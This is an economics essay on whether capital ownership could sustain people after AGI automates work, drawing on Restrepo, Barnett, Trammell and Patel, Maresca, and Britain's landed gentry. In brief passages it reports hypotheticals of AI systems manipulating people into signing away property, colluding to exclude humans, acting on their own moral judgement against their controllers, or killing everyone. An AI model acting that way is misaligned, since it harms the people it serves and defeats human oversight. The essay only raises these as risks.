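# Property rights and human welfare when AI does most of the work

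## The hope of living from ownership, and what it requires

Most households live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that other people's wages largely pay for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people, could end that arrangement. In the extreme case, full automation, AI and robots could do every job more cheaply than people. Many who take this prospect seriously expect people to live instead on what they own, such as shares, land, a pension fund or a stake in a public fund. Others doubt that ownership would remain secure. Who is right depends on what a property right is, who upholds it, and why anyone would keep upholding it once the owners do no work.

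### What an owner has

A property right is a claim, which other people respect or a state enforces, to use an asset, earn from it, exclude others from it and sell it. The economist Armen Alchian, in the online library Econlib, reduces private property to the rights to choose how to use a thing, receive what it yields and exchange it on agreed terms. The owner of a flat can live in it, let it and keep the rent, or sell it. Lawyers and philosophers often speak of a bundle of rights, because an owner can lose one right and keep the others. For example, a conservation rule may forbid the owner of a historic building to knock it down, but she still owns it.

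Owners seldom defend these claims themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and decides to close it. If her employees occupy the plant to keep it running, she can call the police, who will evict them at public expense. Alchian adds that social ostracism also supports property rights, alongside government force. Jennifer's ownership therefore consists partly of how other people will act, including what the police will do when she calls. Economists accordingly separate legal (*de jure*) rights from economic (*de facto*) ones. An owner can keep the legal right long after losing the economic one, and *Economic Property Rights* treats economic rights as central to explaining how people behave.

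Capital here means everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, data centres, buildings and software, together with the financial claims on it. Owners earn money from it through rent, interest, dividends or a higher sale price. Shareholders have less direct control over what they own than landlords do. They own a fraction of a company's value and may sell it freely, but managers run the company, and holding ten shares in a cloud-computing firm doesn't entitle someone to use its servers.

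The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as pay, and the capital share is the fraction that owners of capital receive. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the labour share in the United States fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. It was 63.9 per cent in early 2000. This is weak evidence about AI, because the decline began decades ago and, as GDN Online reported, weaker unions and globalisation contributed much to it. A falling labour share also doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy more automation can lower the labour share while raising average wages, and estimates that the American economy is still in the range where this happens.

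### Why wages may stop supporting people

The clearest account of where this could end is Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes AGI, which he defines as the ability to replace an hour of any kind of human work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. That amount may be very large, and for a therapist it includes whatever extra compute makes up for the missing human touch. Restrepo also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

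He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must increase for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. His examples are arts and crafts, hospitality and, perhaps, academic economics.

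The number of people is more or less fixed. If only people did some bottleneck task, the rest of the economy would pile up behind it, and the price of the task would climb until it paid to spend compute on it. Machines therefore end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. From then on a worker is worth the compute that his or her work frees for other uses. In the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output becomes

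*output = A × (Q + H)*

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace the whole workforce, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. The plus sign carries the result. In the economics of the world before AGI, people and machines typically multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable. After AGI, more compute just adds output of its own. A person's wage settles at *A* times the compute needed to replace that person in the most compute-hungry task he or she can do.

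If a hundred workers can each be replaced by 10 units of compute, and *A* equals 1, an economy with 1,000 units of compute produces 2,000 units of output, and workers receive half. With 999,000 units of compute, it produces a million. Each worker still earns 10, but the labour share falls to 0.1 per cent. Restrepo cites estimates that put a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, all of today's computers together at 10²¹, and the possible long-run total at 10⁵⁴. Today's computers therefore match a hundred thousand brains at most. At the long-run figure, all of humanity would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the world's computing, and the labour share would be close to zero.

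Supplementary work can't make up for too little income from ownership. Firms would automate any such work that paid more than the compute that could replace it, so people would keep only the work that pays too little to be worth automating.

Restrepo also proves that total wages do not fall below their level before AGI, so this is not a prediction of poverty. If part of the workforce moved into a zone without AGI, they could produce just as they used to. A competitive economy already arranges production as efficiently as it can, so the move could not raise output. These workers must therefore already earn at least their old wages outside the zone. Workers as a whole gain, but particular groups can still lose badly, especially when their last unautomated task is automated.

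The proof has one gap, which Restrepo points out himself. It assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, but people in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to bid for them against the AI economy. Barnett (2025) builds a pessimistic case on this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Suppose labour, capital and land have exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a standard production function (the numbers are only for illustration). If AI multiplies the effective workforce and the stock of machines a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, output and land rent both rise about 500-fold, but the wage of each worker, human or AI, falls by half. In an economy of humans alone, subsistence sets a floor on wages, because wages below it shrink the population until they recover. With AI workers, the floor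 is the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

Better technology pushes wages the other way, and Barnett thinks it could keep them up for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, because growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025 he put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century, though he says these are guesses. Restrepo replies to the land problem in a footnote, arguing that wages and land rents together would still rise and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of a country as a whole but doesn't help a tenant, so even the optimistic version of the wage argument depends on who owns what.

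Some commentators answer all this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even when one of them is better at everything. The principle is sound, but as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, it shows who should do which task and doesn't determine what anyone earns. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts an hour or answer 20 calls, and a person can draft one contract or answer one call. For each call answered, the AI system gives up five contracts and the person gives up one, so the person should answer calls. But if the AI system costs a dollar an hour to run, it can answer a call for five cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so the person earns five cents an hour. Whether a person can live on that depends on the price of food, and therefore on land and energy. The same essay gives the example of horses, whose numbers have fallen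 by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe.

Restrepo has a more technical objection. In David Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, only one country needs to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price, and the AI economy would be in that position.

People may keep preferring human athletes, musicians and companions, and some people will earn a good living from such work. But no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who needs one.

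### A fixed fraction of a thousandfold economy

A rentier lives on income from assets rather than from work. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues against the hope of living from ownership but describes it fairly: humanity becomes a rentier class that contributes little or nothing to an immensely productive AI economy and receives most of the surplus because it owns the capital. Millidge grants that this could happen and may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view.

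With enough economic growth, a person could live well on a tiny share of an economy's capital, without depending on anyone's generosity or having to be clever or useful. Suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world's today, and 40 per cent goes to owners of capital. Someone with one ten-billionth of the capital then receives $4,000 a year, which is not enough to live on in a rich country. If the economy grows a thousandfold in real terms and the labour share falls to almost nothing, the same ten-billionth brings in about $10 million a year.

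This depends on the owner's fraction of the capital staying fixed. Suppose the owner spends the whole $4,000 every year while other owners reinvest. At an unchanged rate of return, the income stays at $4,000, which is 1/2,500 of the $10 million, and the owner's fraction of the capital shrinks in the same proportion. Someone who starts with no capital would still have none after a thousandfold increase.

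### The essays that opened the present discussion

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Scott Alexander replied within a week on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). In Alexander's summary of Laine's economic argument, AI takes over all labour, including founding companies, so nobody can rise by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone earns the same return. Fortunes then grow at the same rate and their ranking stops changing, perhaps after a final period in which holders of AI shares pull far ahead. Laine's best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

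Many readers took the essay as advice to save money. Laine later added a note saying they had missed the point, which was that when production depends less on people, states and other institutions have less incentive to care about them, and those who already hold power become harder to dislodge. The essay became part of a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse*, whose comparison with oil states comes up later.

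Alexander's reply lists eight reasons why the ranking by wealth might not become permanent. AI might kill everyone. It might be benevolent enough to equalise fortunes on its own initiative, though he doubts that companies or governments would build an AI to use its own moral judgement when they could have it obey them. Heirs might divide the great fortunes. New inequalities might also appear in unexpected places. If investments grew a thousandfold a year, a person who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. Alexander finds taxation "pretty likely", because voters who tolerate great wealth while it drives growth may lose patience with plutocrats who are immortal and no longer work.

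That last reason gives anyone hoping to live from property grounds for both hope and worry. A state that can protect every shareholder's claim can also tax it away. Alexander's voters also matter only if elections still constrain whoever controls the AI systems, and Laine worries that the forces that made governments listen to voters would be gone. They disagree much less about economics than about whether democratic institutions can outlast the conditions that helped produce them.

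Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, aimed at well-paid people in Silicon Valley who feared falling into a "permanent underclass". He argued that everyone else would be fine even if a few oligarchs took control of the future. He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to charity, and that a tenth of a galactic fortune would buy a great many people a moon each. *On owning galaxies* replied that property always depends on someone's power to defend it, and that gold did not protect the Aztecs from the Spanish. In the comments, Alexander described how ownership might still survive. An AI system trained to serve its users and obey national law would leave the legal system in place, he wrote, and the company leaders and officials in charge of the transition would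 be rich people with little time, and even less desire, to replace it.

### Welfare, share and power

In much of this argument, people are discussing different losses. An owner can lose material welfare, share or power. Material welfare is what a person can consume. Share is the fraction of total wealth that the person holds; for humanity as a whole, it is the fraction that people own, rather than wealth held by or for AI systems. Power is the ability to influence what happens to oneself, and losing it is disempowerment, even if the person is comfortable.

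A family whose income rises tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold is much better off, but its share of total income has fallen by 99 per cent. The lost share hardly matters for most goods, because machines can make more of them, but it matters a great deal for anything in fixed supply, such as land. Land goes to the highest bidder, so the family may have to leave its home if its neighbours' incomes have risen a thousandfold. People can also lose power while remaining well off, like a pensioner who receives a generous cheque but could do nothing if it stopped. Alexander's moon example addresses welfare, whereas Laine's essay was mostly about power. Over time welfare depends on power, because people without power stay well off only as long as someone else chooses to provide for them.

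### Five conditions

For property to support people through full automation, five things have to be true at once.

1. People own enough, and widely enough. Capital ownership is very uneven today, and those with none would depend on transfers or gifts from those with some. Wide ownership also gives more people a reason to defend property when it comes under attack.

2. Their holdings keep pace with growth and with the price of necessities. An owner can fail here without any wrongdoing by anyone, by spending too much or by holding the wrong thing. Alexander points out that the computing revolution did not make IBM's shareholders rich, nor the internet Yahoo's, and he would sooner trust an index fund, which holds a slice of the whole market.

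3. Owners can direct their assets and collect the returns. This is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty an owner has in making a better-informed manager or adviser act in the owner's interest. It grows with the gap in understanding. *On owning galaxies* raises the possibility that an advanced AI could persuade people to sign their property away in a perfectly legal document.

4. The enforcing power has reason to go on enforcing. Governments have often had the strength to expropriate, that is, to take property without the owner's consent or full payment. What has held them back includes law and habit, but also their need for taxpayers, soldiers and investors, and AI labour (productive work done by AI systems and robots) could supply much of what those people supply now.

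5. Those who do the work, including AI systems, accept the arrangement. Jennifer's police can clear a factory because most workers, most of the time, do not occupy factories. If AI systems ran the factory and the police force as well, their acceptance would count for more than anyone else's. *The case for AI property rights* proposes to win it by letting AI systems own property themselves, so that they too would lose if the rules broke down. *On owning galaxies* answers that AI systems might well respect one another's property and leave humans out of the agreement.

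## Trammell and Patel's automated economy, where property rights hold

In December 2025, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about an economy where machines do all the work and nobody takes anyone's property. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines took over the work, or to those of their heirs who saved the most. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), which argued that wealth concentrates across generations, because the rich save more and earn better returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

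Many critics attacked the essay's assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed several that it leaves unstated, including that people survive and remain the main holders of capital, that they still make sensible investment decisions when AI far outthinks them, and that private property rights hold at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He wrote that the conclusion is "basic math" if all this is granted, but he doubts that such a world could exist and expects that AI systems allowed to own capital would soon own nearly all of it. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also found it odd that AI could become so capable and yet remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025.

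Patel replied that the essay took no position on whether human property rights survive. Its introduction does set the narrower task of working out what follows if capital drives growth and Piketty's model applies. Read that way, the essay tests the first two of the five conditions for living from property (owning enough and keeping pace) and assumes the other three.

### Hammers and oases

Economists had a good reason to think that inequality from saving corrects itself. A worker who already has two hammers gets little use from a third. As the rich accumulate hammers, each one earns its owner less, while workers with plenty of tools produce more and can get higher pay. Trammell and Patel also give the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. If they all dig new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their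 combined income drops, and everyone else gets cheap water.

Labour and capital are gross complements when extra capital lowers the owners' share of income in this way, and gross substitutes when it raises that share. Which of the two they are depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative prices change. If wages rise 10 per cent against the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, σ is 0.5. In the standard model where σ stays constant,

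*capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)*

where *K/L* is capital per worker and *c* is a constant. Suppose owners receive a third of all income and capital per worker then grows a thousandfold. With σ at 0.5, their share falls to a twentieth of 1 per cent. With σ at 2, it rises to 94 per cent.

Past evidence mostly suggests that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for most of the record, though it recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. The leading economies have also grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries, whereas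 each advance in technology should have sped growth up if machines could have sustained it by themselves.

Full automation would end the shortage of workers, because robots could do the work and also build more robots. As in Restrepo's model, more capital would then no longer raise wages, and the labour share would fall towards zero. Trammell and Patel argue that this could happen even if some jobs remained, as long as capital was abundant and customers accepted a machine-made alternative to each job's output as a fairly close substitute.

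In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make substitution easier and push up capital's share of income, but he doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires each new machine to earn enough to cover its own loss of value plus the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Rapid progress makes that loss bigger, since next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year, a rate that Trammell and Patel also quote for graphics chips, each new one has to earn about 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below the required level, accumulation stops, perhaps with owners taking 70 or 80 per cent of all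 income. Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would then fall largely on wages, because savers would respond by building less.

His objection matters most to people who own nothing, because a quarter of the income of a vastly larger economy could support a great many workers. The objection matters less for how wealth is divided among owners, since heavy savers would still grow richer relative to light savers, though more slowly.

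Trammell now calls the effect of automation on the capital share ambiguous. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he described how people might get their fill of machine-made goods. Robots would become so plentiful that one more would be worth almost nothing, and people would spend their money on things they want from other people, such as ballet. Something similar has happened with computing, whose share of the economy has been falling even though the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell still expects the capital share to rise, because new machine-made goods keep appearing. A Mongolian economist long ago might have predicted that once people had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

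### Who owns the machines at the start

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. If everyone else held shares in the same index fund, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 as wages dwindled. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

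Share ownership in the United States is very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of listed shares, the next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. That puts the Gini coefficient for listed shares well over 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, even through a fund.

Real estate, usually part or all of a family home, makes up about half of the poorer half's wealth. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost the worst asset to hold through a leap in automation, because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and the very rich won't bid for a million ordinary houses around Kansas City. It is also a poor way to invest in land, since the median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from an ageing building and, in cities,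 from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to become less valuable. But a house still protects its owner from rising rents, which a share portfolio of the same value may not.

### Why the gap keeps widening

Unequal starting positions would not by themselves make inequality grow. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Trammell and Patel think, however, that saving rates and returns will continue to differ.

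Small differences in saving rates compound into large differences in wealth. If two people start with equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year, and one reinvests 80 per cent of the income while the other reinvests half, the first will be about 17 times as rich as the second after a century. If the return is 30 per cent, as it might be in a fast-growing automated economy, the first will be nearly 1,900 times as rich. In the past, falling returns and rising wages worked against this divergence, but in the automated economy they no longer do.

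In the interview with Patel, Trammell added that the heavy savers need not be typical. A person who never tires of owning more capital will save more than one who wants a pleasant life, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. Spending across the economy will then follow that person's tastes. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who also took part, replied that most people accumulate for comfort and admiration, and that past tycoons ended up building libraries. But he had no answer to the point that a few exceptions could be enough to shape the economy this way.

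Attitudes to risk also affect how wealth is distributed. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment, makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run under idealised conditions. Take an asset that each year either triples in value or becomes worthless, with equal odds. Its average gain is 50 per cent, but anyone who stakes everything on it each year will soon be ruined. An investor following the rule stakes a quarter of their wealth each year and gets long-run growth of about 6 per cent a year, while a neighbour who holds cash at zero interest gets none. Trammell and Patel write that, with equal saving and equal opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. The cautious neighbour still has the same amount of money, but it is now a tiny share of total wealth.

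Large investors can also buy stakes in private firms that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time of the essay. Many of these firms owe much of their value to secret technology, which only a large investor can afford to examine properly. If inequality became extreme, companies would also have less reason to list on a stock exchange, since everyone outside a small group would have little money to invest.

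Events in 2026 have weakened this part of the argument. The rocket and AI company SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Many Americans will own a little of both without choosing to. Choe (2026) explained in *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* that workplace pension accounts increasingly hold index funds, and that Nasdaq now adds some very large companies to its main index after only 15 trading days. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that experts expected Anthropic to reach pension accounts the same way. Trammell had already said in June that private firms made up well under a fifth of the market value of sizeable American companies, and that he expected it to get easier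 to buy a share of the whole economy. Even so, only founders and early backers gained from these companies' fastest years of growth, and a listing doesn't help people who have no savings to invest.

A similar gap could open between countries. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their many underused workers much more productive. Once machines can fully replace workers, having many workers is no longer an advantage, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. Natural resources offer limited help, since they earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own much of what lies in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. In the interview, Trammell advised such countries to start investing in the global economy now, through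 a national fund or by subsidising citizens' purchases of shares. If machine-made goods become very cheap, he said, even small savings could buy a lot.

Families would face the same problem across generations. Young people now build wealth by saving from their wages, and without wages they would depend on what their parents gave them and when. If people lived much longer and parents held on to their money, a person might wait most of a lifetime for an inheritance. A family that spent its fortune would have no way to earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more trusts that stop heirs from spending freely. AI may be better than people at sticking to such rules. Great fortunes have usually broken up because the owner died and a careless heir spent the money, and longer lives and these trusts would make that less common.

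### A rush to save before AI arrives

If wealth at the transition matters this much, people who expect the transition have a reason to save now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what they would do.

The model contains a large number of identical households that work, save and own capital. Each year there is some chance that transformative AI will arrive. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the pay for it now goes to whoever controls the AI. A household with capital *k*, where the average household has *K*, receives AI labour in proportion to

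*(k/K)^λ*

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At zero, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one a robot to replace its lost earnings. At 1, a household twice as rich as another gets twice as much. At 2 it gets four times as much, and at 4 it gets sixteen times as much. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would divide AI labour this way.

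For the chance of arrival each year, Maresca uses two sets of forecasts, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put more weight on the next few years. The model then gives these interest rates for the first year after households come to hold such beliefs:

| λ | One-year rate (Cotra) | 30-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | 30-year rate (Metaculus) |
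|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

When λ is zero, only the expectation of faster growth affects interest rates, and the one-year rate is about 3 per cent. When λ is raised so that control of AI labour depends on wealth, the one-year rate more than triples under either forecast, but raising λ further adds little.

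The increase comes from a second benefit of owning capital. A machine earns its ordinary return and also entitles its owner to more AI labour if transformative AI arrives next year. Lending money brings no such entitlement, so lenders demand extra interest to compensate. This extra interest is higher when transformative AI is more likely to arrive, when λ is higher, and when the household expects AI workers to earn more. Meanwhile, the new saving builds so much capital that each machine earns less in production, but interest rates stay high.

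Households in the model initially save about 80 per cent of output. When λ is zero, they instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. The households are identical, so they all increase their saving by the same amount and end up with the same shares as before, but consume less along the way. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

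Maresca calls the 80 per cent figure extreme and says that real obstacles, such as limits on borrowing, would lower it. The forecasts also come from people who follow AI closely, while most households probably expect life to go on much as it is. A larger limitation for Trammell and Patel's argument is that the model's households are identical, so none can fall behind the others. A real family that spends everything it earns on rent and food couldn't compete with others by saving more. The model also assumes that wealth held when AI arrives buys control of AI labour, so it shows how people might behave if they believed this but offers no evidence that it will happen.

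### Whether a smaller share does any harm

Thompson, writing in Stratechery, wonders why any of this would be a problem. If AI can do everything, he argues, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He suspects that Trammell and Patel are really worried about envy, since people judge their lives by comparison and may feel poor amid plenty. But he argues that anyone who assumes envy will last should also assume that people will keep wanting things made and done by other people, and that this desire will create jobs.

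Zvi would gladly let other people own galaxies if he got a thousand times his current wealth and an end to ageing. He cites a recent meta-study in *Nature* which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being. But by Zvi's account, Patel finds it hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies because of early investments, even if everyone else could make $10 million a year.

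Zvi has the better argument on material welfare, but Thompson's version leaves out a step. A robot that can make anything still makes it for its owner or for a paying customer, and a person with neither capital nor wages can't pay. Zvi accepts that such people would need redistribution or charity to survive, but he points out that supporting them would cost little. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a 1 per cent tax would give eight billion people $125,000 each a year.

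A government would still have to impose that tax and keep it in place, and people with a smaller share of wealth may have less power to make it do so. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says the rational fear about inequality is that the rich will convert money into political influence. Trammell and Patel believe democracy could outlast the usefulness of human labour.

### Falling behind the price of necessities

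Even people who do own something could lose their living without anyone robbing them. Suppose a family's fortune would pay for 100 years of necessities at today's prices, meaning somewhere to live, food and energy. The family reinvests everything it earns, but the prices of land, food and energy rise 5 percentage points a year faster than the fortune grows. After *t* years, the fortune will buy

*100 × e^(−0.05t)*

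years of necessities. It is down to a single year's worth after ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 years, and this is before the family has spent anything. If the family also pays for its necessities out of the fortune, the money runs out in about 36 years. By then it might be able to afford far more computing and entertainment than today, and be unable to pay for a place to live.

If the fortune instead grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the price of necessities, a much smaller one is enough. A family with enough to buy 20 years of necessities could live on it forever.

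Many goods would probably become cheaper for the family. Thompson points out that farming employed 81 per cent of American workers in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later, while food became far cheaper. Goods in fixed supply are the exception, but they endanger the family only when someone richer wants them too. A comment on *On owning galaxies* quotes a scenario in which everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable for the average person. Nobody needs a penthouse, but people do need farmland, and buyers who want it for solar panels and robot factories might outbid farmers.

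Trammell and Patel expect the share of income that goes to natural resources to stay near its present 5 per cent for a long time. They presume it would rise to 100 per cent if the economy approached the limits of technology and filled the world with panels and factories. If the supply of resources were fixed, they would then be 20 times as expensive relative to total income. In the worst case, a family's necessities would consist only of raw resources. If its fortune grew as fast as the economy, 100 years' worth of necessities would shrink to five, and the 5-point gap could last for only about 60 years. The fortune would fall to one year's worth only if it also grew more slowly than the economy.

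If investors could see that land was going to outperform everything else, they would buy it straight away, and its price would jump early instead of climbing slowly over 60 years. People who already owned land would gain from the jump. Those who held cash, bonds or shares in the wrong companies would lose, as would those who owned nothing and paid rent. A fund that included land, mines and power companies would protect its owners from much of this risk, and a paid-off home would cover the cost of shelter, but a tenant on a fixed pension would have no such protection.

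## British landowners during industrialisation: owning a shrinking share

Land can also become a smaller share of a country's wealth. From the late eighteenth century onwards, the rest of the British economy outgrew land, most of which belonged to a small class of landowners. The state did not confiscate their estates, and many of their descendants are still rich, but as a class they went from owning most of the country's capital to owning a small part of it.

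Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* treats Britain's landowners as a precedent for people who hope to live on the work of AI. The landowners lived on income from their property, dominated politics, and had plenty of capital when factories, canals and railways needed it. Their share of the economy still shrank, which suggests that owning the old economy is not enough to own the new one.

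### What the landowners had

*Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) reports that capital was mostly land in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* puts farmland at nearly two-thirds of British capital around 1700 and at less than 2 per cent today. The economist John Kay writes that inheriting an estate was the main way to become wealthy two centuries ago.

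The historian Eric Evans writes that by 1873, when the government surveyed land ownership, 7,000 people out of 32 million owned more than 80 per cent of the United Kingdom. In England, 363 people had more than 10,000 acres each. The economic historian Eric Jones estimates that estates of that size covered a quarter of the country.

*Two centuries of farmland prices in England* (Jadevicius, Huston and colleagues, 2018) found that the price of farmland rose 0.33 per cent a year faster than inflation between 1781 and 2013, which slightly more than doubled its real value. (Counting from 1801, the rate is 0.71 per cent and the price rises to about four and a half times its starting level.) But an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, roughly Britain's average, becomes about a hundred times larger over the same 232 years. If a family had kept all its land and spent the rents, its wealth relative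 to the size of the economy would have fallen to about 2 per cent of its original level.

### Cheap grain, death duties and the great sale

From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap overseas grain to Britain, and farm incomes fell. David Grigg, an agricultural geographer, found that the average rent per acre dropped 29 per cent between 1877 and 1901. On the Holkham estate in Norfolk, rents fell 45 per cent in about twenty years, and even then the estate struggled to find tenants. In 1892, every farm tenant on the Duke of Wellington's estate at Stratfield Saye was getting 30 per cent off the rent.

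Good management did not protect landowners. Johnny Arkwright of Hampton Court in Herefordshire sat on the council of the Royal Agricultural Society and invested heavily in his tenants' farms, yet Beale's *Decline and Fall* (2007) counts him among a generation of landowners who faced losing their tenants, their income and eventually their homes. He was a great-grandson of Richard Arkwright, the cotton mill pioneer, and his family had moved the money it made in industry into land.

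Many landowners had little freedom to sell because their land was under a family settlement, which made the head of the family only a "tenant for life" with a right to the income. The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 gave life tenants the power to sell, though the proceeds still belonged to the settlement. By then the depression had driven land prices down, and many families waited until after 1910 for a better price. Like the trusts in Trammell and Patel's economy, settlements kept heirs from spending the capital, but they also made it hard for families to sell land while its value was falling.

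Taxes took a growing part of what was left. The top rate of estate duty rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. For a family that pays once every thirty years, a 40 per cent duty is equivalent to an annual tax of about 1.7 per cent of its wealth. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, however, doubted that death duties explained much of the selling by the grandest families after the First World War. Fear of what later governments might do, after the tax-raising "People's Budget" of 1909, may have mattered more.

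Historians disagree about how much land these families sold. In 1921 the *Estates Gazette* announced that a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. That would be 6 to 8 million acres, perhaps the largest transfer since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, but *England Changing Hands* (2016) qualifies the figure with "if accurate". Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives the usual estimate as about 6 million acres between 1910 and 1921, and notes that John Beckett and Michael Turner have challenged this estimate and Thompson has defended it.

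### Where the money went

Selling land at a fair price does not make a landowner poorer, so the size of the sales matters less than it seems. Most buyers were the farmers already renting the land.

Rothery follows one family, the Strodes of Devon, through the change. In 1873 they owned just under 2,800 acres, which brought in £2,726 a year, or about 2.9 per cent of the land's value. In the summer of 1919 they put land with a reserve price of £43,095 up for auction. Within months George Strode told his broker to invest £22,000 in eleven securities, with £15,000 of it in Australian state bonds paying between 3.5 and 5 per cent. He objected to some rubber shares as too speculative.

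The Strodes now had a better income and no farm buildings to repair. But a bond pays a fixed sum however much the economy grows, so they had protected their wealth without buying much of a stake in future growth. Someone who sells a house to buy government bonds before full automation would be doing the same.

Among the gentry more widely, fortunes held up. Rothery studied 250 heads of landed families in three counties who died between 1870 and 1935. They left over £19 million in personal wealth, around £78,000 each, and the averages show no general decline. But until 1926 the records left out property in family settlements, so an heir who freed land from a settlement and sold it could seem to have become richer. The sums are also in the pounds of the day, and Britain's national income in those pounds roughly quadrupled over the period, so a fortune that held steady shrank relative to national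 income.

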